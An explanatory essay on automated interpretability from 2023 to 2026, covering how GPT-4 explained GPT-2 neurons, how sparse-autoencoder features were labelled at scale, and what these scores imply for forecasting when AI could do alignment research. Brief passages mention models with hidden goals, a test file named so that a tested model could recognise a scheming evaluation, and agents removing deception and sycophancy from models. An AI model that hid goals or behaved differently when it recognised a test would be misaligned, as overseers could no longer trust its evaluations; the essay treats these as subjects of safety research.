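# Progress in automated interpretability from 2023 to 2026 as evidence on when AI could do alignment research

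## What is being automated and what is being forecast

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to explain the inner parts of neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers it learns in training, not from rules a programmer wrote, so its developers can run it without knowing how it reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out how, and for a long time they did most of this work by hand. In 2023 OpenAI had one language model, GPT-4, write short descriptions of parts of an older one, GPT-2. The study called GPT-4 the explainer and GPT-2 the subject model, and researchers still use both terms. By 2026 language models with tools were running their own experiments on subject models.

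Interpretability is a branch of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Its record is an obvious source of evidence on when AI could do alignment research in general, because language models have taken over parts of the work and researchers have published scores for their performance. How useful those scores are for forecasting depends on which parts the models took over and what the forecast is about.

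### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Much of this computation happens in neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own learned weights, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple function (a common one turns every negative value into zero). The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron has one activation for each token, so a natural way to find out what it does is to collect the tokens where its activation is highest and look for what they have in common.

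The inputs that activate a neuron are often unrelated, which seems to make it harder to explain than a neuron that responds only to words for colours. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition to the definition. At least two distinct concepts must produce large activations, and interfering with those activations must change the model's behaviour with respect to both.

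The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, instead of its own neuron. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. If the network uses more than that, the directions overlap a little, so when one concept is present, several others seem faintly present too. This causes little trouble when the concepts are sparse, meaning each is rarely present, because two overlapping concepts will seldom appear together.

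Superposition is still a hypothesis in large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons can become polysemantic without it. Suppose a model tracks two features, French text and legal citations, in a layer with two neurons. If French is the direction (1, 0) and legal citations are (0, 1), each neuron has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes French roughly (0.7, 0.7) and legal citations roughly (−0.7, 0.7). The directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition, but the second neuron now responds equally to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that a rotation is enough to produce polysemantic units, and that they also appear in models with spare capacity.

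Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in their lecture notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that a neuron may have no description that is both short and true. Under either account, then, a low score on such a neuron does not necessarily mean that the explainer did its job badly.

Hence the move from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. If *h* is the list of activations at some token and *φ* is the feature's direction, the product *φ*·*h* measures roughly how strongly the feature is present there. The whole list is then, approximately, a weighted sum of features:

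*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

with most of the weights *α* at zero for any given token. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of this kind, supply the directions in large dictionaries. How far the picture holds is open. Researchers have found concepts that do not sit on a single straight direction, and Barez and colleagues treat the linear view as an approximation that works in some settings.

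A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task inside a model. A textbook example is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do this together. The first head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also stores the information that B came before it. The second head, operating at the last B, uses that information to find C and predict it as the next token. Explaining a circuit therefore requires explaining both its components and how information moves between them.

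### The steps of an interpretability project

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. These steps describe the middle of a project well, but six steps are better for asking what AI has taken over, because somebody also has to pick the problem and decide how much the answer matters. In an invented example, a chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, and a team wants to know why.

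1. Choose a question. The team asks what inside the model sets off the refusal. It could have asked how common such refusals are, which needs no interpretability at all.
2. Choose the unit to study: neurons, features, attention heads, a circuit. The team settles on the features of one middle layer.
3. Gather examples. It collects passages that activate a suspicious feature strongly, and others that do not.
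4. State a hypothesis: this feature responds to violent verbs, whatever their object, and pushes the model towards refusing.
5. Test it by intervention. The team suppresses the feature and sees whether the model now answers. It then adds the feature during a question about baking and sees whether the model refuses.
6. Judge whether the result holds and matters. Does it survive other verbs and other phrasings? Does it account for most of the wrong refusals or for three of them?

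Gathering examples takes some judgment, because the choice of texts can change the interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators interpreted the same direction in dramatically different ways depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Hypotheses are easy to form, since strongly activating examples often suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize the field for commonly presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

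Intervening on the model addresses this problem but has its own limits. In a standard version, called patching, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the activations of one component, and inserts them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

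The next step is to judge whether the circuit explains enough of the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with circuit research, including that a circuit can reproduce a model's average behaviour on a task but still be a poor guide to individual inputs, and that researchers have tended to study tasks that are simple to define. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance. That may well be enough to track down a bug, but it isn't enough to rule out a hidden goal, because the goal could be in the unexplained part.

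Some of these steps are easier to automate than others. A fixed program can gather examples, but the cycle of forming and testing hypotheses is harder to specify. Sharkey and colleagues observe that circuit researchers rely on intuition, invent custom experiments and repeat this cycle several times, but usually publish only the final description. A language model that learns from papers will therefore have seen few of the discarded attempts. At the start and end of a project, it is less clear what a program would optimise. Barez and colleagues recommend a workflow in which automated systems extract, rank, explain and check candidate features, while people define the scope, audit a sample, investigate failures and interpret the implications. This is advice on prudent practice, so it provides little evidence about what models can do.

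It is also unclear whether labour is the bottleneck. Atkinson and Feucht concluded in December 2024 that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because nobody knows which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take. A month later, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that even fully automating the existing pipelines would not yield satisfactory explanations. If they were right, speeding up steps three to five would mostly produce more results like those the field already had.

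### Substantial alignment research

The forecasts are about when AI could do substantial alignment research, which is broader than interpretability. Substantial here means that AI does most of the work in alignment projects, including designing studies and judging results, while people set the goals. Two related achievements are easy to confuse with this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Success on a crisp task, such as writing the code for a study, is verifiable, and experts agree on what counts as correct. Reasonable experts may differ on a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Alignment research involves an unusual number of fuzzy tasks. A developer who wants a more capable model can measure capability on a benchmark and try again.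 But researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they use proxies (tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, readings of internal activations) and must then argue that the results are evidence about the real case.

Even the crisp parts involve judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a research agent names its evaluation file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell what it is being tested for, even though the code may run perfectly.

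The other related activity is completing a set task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 received one known failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and had to train it out of a model. Benchmarks fixed in advance measured whether a remedy worked. The paper suggests that such agents might not need research guidance from experienced people. But the assignment specified both the failure and the measure of success, and the paper distinguishes this work from alignment problems where success is hard to check.

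Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same gradient using an engineer's career. A newcomer does assigned tasks, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced engineer is given a goal, such as "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load", and designs the approach. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. To do substantial alignment research, an AI would need to work at the middle level throughout and judge the results soundly, while people would still choose the goals.

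*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets a higher bar. Its "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) is AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Reaching an alignment MVP does not imply what Carlsmith calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. A date forecast for one of these milestones does not apply to the others, which could come much earlier or later.

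Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it, which shows why an interpretability score measures so little of a project. Researchers judge "number-go-up" work by whether a metric improved, normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts something new, and conceptual research mostly by thinking it over. A single interpretability project can contain all three. Improving an explanation's automatic score is number-go-up work, intervening on the model is normal science, and working out what the finding implies for the safety of a future model is largely conceptual.

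### What a record needs before it can support a forecast

Forecasting from past results means extending a trend, and scores from different years form a trend only if they are comparable. The interpretability scores are comparable if they meet four conditions.

Higher scores are evidence of progress only if the task and the scoring stay the same. Labelling a feature in a large model is a different task from labelling a neuron in a small one, and a higher score on it may only mean that it was easier. Barez and colleagues describe a field whose methods use incompatible metrics, which makes results on the same behaviour hard to compare.

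People must also have taken the test and been scored the same way. Without a human baseline, a score of 0.5 could be half of what an expert achieves or all of it, and a forecast about AI taking over researchers' work depends on which it is.

The last condition is that we know what caused the improvement. If an explanation score rises because the explainer got better, one may expect the next generation of models to push it further. But the score can also rise because someone found better units to explain, gave the explainer more examples, or replaced the scorer. Atkinson and Feucht recount that in OpenAI's neuron study, scores rose steeply when the researchers replaced neurons with directions they had optimised to be explainable. That gain came from a human idea about step two, so it is not evidence of how fast language models improve as researchers.

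A sound series of measurements would give the newest language model the same test every spring, with the same instructions and tools. For example, the test might be to explain 200 neurons from one small model, with one fixed program scoring the explanations from 0 to 1. Suppose a group of researchers averaged 0.6 and the models scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in successive years. The models would then match the researchers two years after the last test if the trend stayed linear, which is debatable. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a related method for its time horizons, with the working time of skilled people as the unit.

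Now suppose the test changes every year. In the first year, the model explains neurons, and its explanations score a correlation of 0.3. In the second, it labels features, and its labels pick out the right passages 75 per cent of the time. In the third, it searches whole models for a planted flaw and finds it in four cases out of ten. Each result may be more impressive than the last, but the three numbers have no common unit, so they don't form a trend.

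Fixed tests become less useful over time because models reach the maximum score or the test leaks into their training data. Barez and colleagues cite work in which a single copy of a benchmark in the training text was enough to inflate scores. A field may therefore have good reasons to keep changing its tests, but doing so makes results harder to compare.

Even a sound series of results can forecast progress only on the task it measures. To extend the forecast from labelling the 200 neurons to doing substantial alignment research, we need a further reason to believe that AI's ability to choose questions and judge results improves along with its labelling. General benchmarks have not yet provided that reason. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for forecasting the automation of AI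 research and development as a whole. Among their ideas for future work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which would take the logs of finished research projects, including notes, meeting records and code, and measure how well an agent continues the projects compared with people. This would measure the judging of results on a fixed scale with a human baseline.

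## GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2 (2023)

OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al.) in May 2023. The study is a good place to start this record because it used one automatic scoring method on every neuron of one model and also had people write explanations. The model was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 48 layers and 6,400 neurons of the kind studied in each layer. That makes 307,200 neurons, far more than people could realistically describe by hand.

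### From top passages to a score

Before GPT-4 is used, a program runs a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and records every neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023), which reworked the method, gives the amount of text as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, the program selects the five excerpts with the highest activations.

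GPT-4, the explainer, then receives these five excerpts as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation next to it, and writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. It described one neuron in the fifth layer as responding to citations, which the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates with the reference "Testament of Moses 1:16–17".

The last step tests the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the explanation and some new excerpts, but not the real activations. For each token, it estimates from 0 to 10 how strongly a neuron that fits the explanation would activate. The simulation score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. The idea is that anyone should be able to predict where a neuron will activate from a good explanation alone.

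If *a* is the real activation at a token, *s* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages over all the tokens in the test, the score is

score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² )

A score of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Here is an invented neuron that activates strongly on "red" and weakly on "roses", with two candidate explanations:

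| | They | sell | red | garden | roses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | |
| Simulated from "the colour red" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "descriptions of flowers" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.53 |

The real activations average 2 and differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0. The estimates from "the colour red" also average 2 and differ from it by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two lists of differences term by term and adding the products gives 60. The squares of the differences add up to 48 in the first list and 80 in the second, and 60/√(48 × 80) is about 0.97. The same calculation for "descriptions of flowers" gives 40/√(48 × 120), or about 0.53.

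The score depends only on the pattern of the estimates. If the simulator had estimated 1 instead of 10 for "red", the first explanation would still score 0.97. The second explanation, "descriptions of flowers", is wrong about "garden" and badly exaggerates "roses", but it still scores more than three times the average for GPT-4's real explanations.

### Random-only, top-and-random and ablation scoring

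The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator receives. Random-only scoring uses random excerpts to measure how well an explanation predicts the neuron's activations in ordinary text, but a neuron may rarely activate. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a unit that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. Five random 64-token excerpts contain 320 tokens in total. If the mentions are scattered evenly through the text, there is a 97 per cent chance that none of these tokens activates the unit, in which case the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

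Top-and-random scoring avoids this by adding excerpts in which the neuron is highly active. A typical test uses five of these top excerpts and five random ones. But it rarely catches explanations that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. It can only fail if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions that year, the chance of this is about half a per cent, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it covers will almost always get a perfect score.

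Other researchers reached the same conclusion. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes that top-and-random scoring penalises underestimates more than overestimates. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision, meaning they do little to reveal cases the explanation wrongly includes.

A simulation can also score moderately well without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose we add a second excerpt of five tokens to the flower example, and none of them activate the neuron. A simulation that predicts 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.42. It distinguishes the active excerpt from the inactive one, but its predictions would be the same whether the neuron responded to "red", "garden" or "They".

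Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using 400 neurons from OpenAI's released data. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. The data files list each neuron's top excerpts first, so Chen also tried a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts. The rule scored 0.227. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the simulator had no information about which excerpts came first, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. Even so, a score of around 0.2 is weak evidence that an explanation describes what a neuron responds to.

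Neither kind of correlation measures whether the explanation captures what matters for GPT-2's output. Bills and colleagues had a third method for this, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 is running. A program then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For comparison, the program repeats the run with the neuron fixed at its average activation, which amounts to having no explanation at all. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

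ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

where *D* is the average divergence from the model's normal output. If fixing the neuron at its average changes the output by 0.020 and the simulated activations change it by only 0.005, the score is 0.75. An explanation that is no better than the average gets 0, and a misleading one can get less. Unlike correlation, this method is sensitive to the size of the estimates, so they first have to be on the neuron's own scale.

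The team mostly used correlation scoring because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and they found correlation to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, since a phrase could help GPT-4 predict activations but mean little to a human reader.

### Most of the explanations scored poorly

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 in the released data, still under 0.6 per cent. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, puts the average score at about 0.15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the estimates account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 per cent and 0.15 to about 2 per cent.

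The successes were also concentrated among the easier neurons. Scores fell in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-explained neurons were in the early layers. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and said GPT-4 had failed to understand many of the interesting ones. The team did find some striking neurons, including one that activates on "had" only when the text is about how things might have been different, and another that activates when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. An explanation would be too broad, for example, if it named only a word when the neuron responds to that word only in certain contexts.

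GPT-4's explanations scored lower than those written by human contractors, who may themselves do worse than interpretability researchers would. The contractors' scores were also low, so GPT-4's average of 0.15 is closer to human performance than it looks, and much of the shortfall must have come from something other than the explainer. Many neurons may have no short description. Some good explanations may also have scored badly because GPT-4 applied them poorly when simulating neurons, a task at which the team found it was also worse than people.

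### What raised the scores

OpenAI varied the size of each model in turn. More capable explainers wrote better explanations, but the improvement was slow. More capable simulators made better predictions. But scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. OpenAI suggested this might be because larger models have more later layers, which are harder to explain.

The effect of the explainer's capability matters most for forecasting, and it depended on how the researchers presented the data. OpenAI's original prompt listed every token with its activation, which made the text long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler prompt, called Summary, that showed the plain text followed by a list of the highly activating tokens and was less than half as long. They scored the explanations with a cheaper simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and five of the researchers also rated explanations from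 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Explainer | Prompt | Simulation score on random neurons | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 0.096 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Summary | 0.125 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 0.121 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | Summary | 0.124 | 4.40 |

GPT-4 was clearly ahead of GPT-3.5 with the original prompt, but with the simpler one the two models had almost the same simulation score and similar human ratings. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers tested GPT-4 on fewer neurons, and a weak simulator may hide real differences between explanations. Still, the simpler prompt raised GPT-3.5's simulation score by about as much as switching to GPT-4 did.

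Bills and colleagues also improved scores by letting GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its first explanation, a program recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation to fit the results. For a neuron that activates on "stop" only after "don't", the first explanation might be "the word stop". GPT-4 could then propose sentences such as "the bus stop is closed" and narrow the explanation when the neuron doesn't activate. This is a small version of the cycle of hypothesis and test that researchers go through by hand. In 2023 it was one fixed stage in a pipeline, and later agents extended it by choosing their own inputs.

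The largest gain by far came from explaining directions in a layer's activations instead of individual neurons. The team started with a random direction and had GPT-4 explain and simulate it as if it were a neuron. They then kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them. Because a direction's activation is a simple product, calculus gives the adjustment that raises the correlation fastest. GPT-4 then explained the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeated. In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that the directions' average is higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of the neurons.

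The increase from 0.147 to 0.718 with the same explainer is evidence that neurons are poor units to explain. It is weaker evidence about how well GPT-4 understood GPT-2, because the procedure adjusts the direction until it fits the explanation. This should work for any concept that can be predicted from the layer's activations, whether or not GPT-2 uses that direction in its computation. Sparse autoencoders, which soon replaced this search, learn their directions without using explanations.

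### An audit of the best explanations

OpenAI released its explanations and scores, so other researchers could test them in other ways. In September 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of 300 neurons, chosen at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each explanation strictly, as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else.

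For the observational part of the audit, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted an explanation and wrote a sentence containing each. The researchers recorded how often these sentences activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, over 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid.

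On average, the neurons activated on 64 per cent of the strings that their explanations covered (the precision), and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on Wednesday in one test sentence but not on Thursday in another. The average F1 score, the standard way of combining precision and recall, was 0.56. It was zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain information, but much less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

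The recall figure is arguably too harsh. The audit counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations accounted for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, and GPT-4 was given only top-activating excerpts when it wrote them. The precision figure is harder to excuse, because over a third of the strings that the explanations covered did not activate the neuron at all, an error that top-and-random scoring tends to miss. The simulation score also did not predict how well an explanation did in the audit. Among these 300 neurons, its correlation with the F1 score was −0.1, although a weak correlation is expected because their simulation scores all lie between 0.8 and 1.

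The other part of the audit tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's behaviour as their explanations implied. Huang and colleagues used a form of patching. If a neuron represents years, patching its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. Then they used the explanations and their scores to rank the neurons in a layer, patched a growing share of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how often the model's answer changed as expected.

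For most tasks, neurons that ranked highly had about the same effect as random neurons. The exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than chance. A much simpler method that used no explanations did better than the explanations on every task. It picked the neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test inputs.

The audit suggests that using neurons as the unit of explanation is part of the problem, but not all of it. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's answer, so even a perfect description of a single neuron would have failed such a test. However, the simple correlation method found important neurons that GPT-4's explanations did not identify. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that the correlation method ranked highest accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

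Huang and colleagues also questioned whether ordinary English is suitable for explanations. More than 30 per cent of the explanations in OpenAI's data contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and its accuracy depends on the reading. They suggested that a programming language might be better. That would make explanations easier to check, but the method would lose some of its appeal, which was that anybody could read the output.

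### OpenAI's prediction

OpenAI presented the study as part of a plan to automate alignment research. It did not present the explanations as good, but argued that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development" and that, as models became more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, "we will find better explanations".

This prediction can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that better explainers will write better explanations of the same neurons. The study's results favoured this, since scores rose with the explainer's capability and the scores of human-written explanations showed room for improvement. But Lee and colleagues closed most of the gap between two generations of explainer with a simpler prompt, which complicates this evidence. The human-written explanations also scored low, which suggests that even a perfect explainer might not explain neurons well.

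The study's results were evidence against the broad reading, which is that explanations will keep up with the models developers want to understand. Safety depends on whether that reading is right, because people worry mainly about models more capable than GPT-2. Scores fell as the subject model grew, and they fell faster than they rose with a better explainer. GPT-4 was also explaining a model roughly a thousand times smaller than itself, if outside estimates of GPT-4's size are right. If developers always used their best model to explain itself, the score could fall from one generation to the next even as the explainer improved.

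OpenAI also said that the method explained when a neuron activates, but not what the activation is for. A neuron that activates on full stops could be helping the model to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. The company hoped eventually to explain whole circuits, and to have models form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher would. It wanted to use such techniques to find safety problems in its largest models, but said the techniques needed much more work before they could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

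## Labelling dictionaries of features by the million (2023 to 2025)

OpenAI's neuron study had found that GPT-4 explained some directions in a layer far better than it explained neurons, but the study had adjusted those directions to fit the explanations. Sparse autoencoders find features without using an explainer, and in the autumn of 2023 two groups showed that these features also scored higher than neurons. Within a year, researchers had millions of them to label.

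### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the activation list *h* as a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. It first computes how active each feature is:

*α*ᵢ = max(0, *φ*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *φ*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a learned number. A negative *b*ᵢ works as a threshold, so a faint overlap with another feature's direction doesn't count as activity. The network then multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds the results to get *ĥ*, a reconstruction of the original list.

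Training adjusts the directions and thresholds over millions of activations to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + …)

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The other term penalizes total activity, with a weight, *λ*, that researchers set. Without the penalty, the network could use hundreds of features for every token, and no single feature would need to mean anything. The directions all have length 1 because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the activities.

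Suppose again that French text is the direction (1, 0) and legal citations are (0, 1), and that the activation at a citation in a French judgment is (2, 2). The SAE can write this as 2 × French plus 2 × legal citation, at a penalty of 4*λ*. If its dictionary also contains the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can write the same activation as 2.83 × that direction, at a penalty of 2.83*λ*. If French legal citations are common enough to be worth a dictionary entry, training therefore favours giving them their own feature, even when the subject model represents the two concepts only separately.

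The features thus depend partly on the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on one model. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary merges into broader ones. Cunningham and colleagues were less sure that a correct set exists. When they varied *λ*, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as the right one.

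### Why features scored higher than neurons

Cunningham and colleagues kept OpenAI's top-and-random scoring almost unchanged. GPT-4 again explained each unit from five excerpts, but GPT-3.5 was the simulator. They studied Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random directions, on the individual numbers in the model's activation list, and on directions from two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis.

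The SAE features scored well above all of these in the early layers, about the same as independent component analysis in layer 4, and hardly better than the alternatives in the final layer. Many individual scores were still poor. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and GPT-4 described the one with the negative score as "actions performed by a subject or object".

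GPT-4 explained every kind of unit in this comparison, so the difference in scores can't come from a better explainer. The likely reason is that a sparse feature activates on few tokens, and those tokens tend to have one thing in common, which five excerpts are enough to show. Five excerpts for a polysemantic neuron may show only one of its meanings, or several that no short phrase covers.

SAEs' higher scores may come partly from better-chosen directions, and not only from undoing superposition. For example, a rotation can separate two concepts that two neurons had mixed. Cunningham and colleagues got similar scores from dictionaries with fewer features than the layer has dimensions, and a dictionary that small doesn't need overlapping directions.

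Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and trained the SAE on 8 billion activations. One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered the full range of activation, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if you look only at its top examples. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. Anything above 8 was quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

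Anthropic's model Claude then explained the features and neurons, and its explanations also predicted activations better for features than for neurons. In a further test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This is stronger evidence than an activation score, because the SAE was trained without information about the model's output.

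The dictionaries also left out some of the information in the activations, and even perfect labels would not describe what was missing. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from 25 to 40. In the Anthropic model, the 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of what the neurons contributed to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent.

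### EleutherAI's pipeline

In 2024 researchers began training dictionaries on models that people were using. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) report in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that Google's open dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models hold tens of millions of features. They expected the largest open models to need hundreds of millions, if not billions.

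Simulation was too expensive at this scale. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI, built an open pipeline with cheaper scoring methods. The 2025 version of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* links to the code, which is named Delphi.

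The pipeline does one-shot labelling. A program runs the subject model on 10 million tokens of text, records where each feature activates and selects 32-token passages. The explainer receives these passages with the activating tokens marked and writes one short description of the feature. It can't ask for more passages or test the feature on a sentence of its own.

The new scores measure how well a label separates activating text from non-activating text. In detection, the scorer (another language model) is given the label and five passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether these are the tokens that activate the feature. For example, if a label mentions positions in American football, the scorer might correctly classify a passage on coaches of the offensive line in detection from the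 topic alone. In fuzzing, if the marked word is "about", the scorer has to recognize that "about" is not a football position.

These scores take less compute because the scorer writes much less. Simulating a feature on five passages of 32 tokens takes 160 estimates, while detection and fuzzing each take five ones or zeros. Researchers can therefore test a label on many more passages, including ones that activate the feature only weakly. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 that did not activate it. A random label scores about 0.5.

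Two other scores were even quicker to compute. Surprisal scoring measures whether a language model predicts the activating passages better when given the label. Embedding scoring uses the label as a search query and checks whether it retrieves those passages.

Comparing 2024 results with those from 2023 depends on how well these scores agree with simulation. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection, 0.33 for embedding and 0.20 for surprisal. A set of labels that scores well on detection could therefore get a mediocre score on simulation.

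EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 as the explainer, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The cost per label fell from about 13 cents to about half a cent with Claude, or less than a tenth of a cent with Llama.

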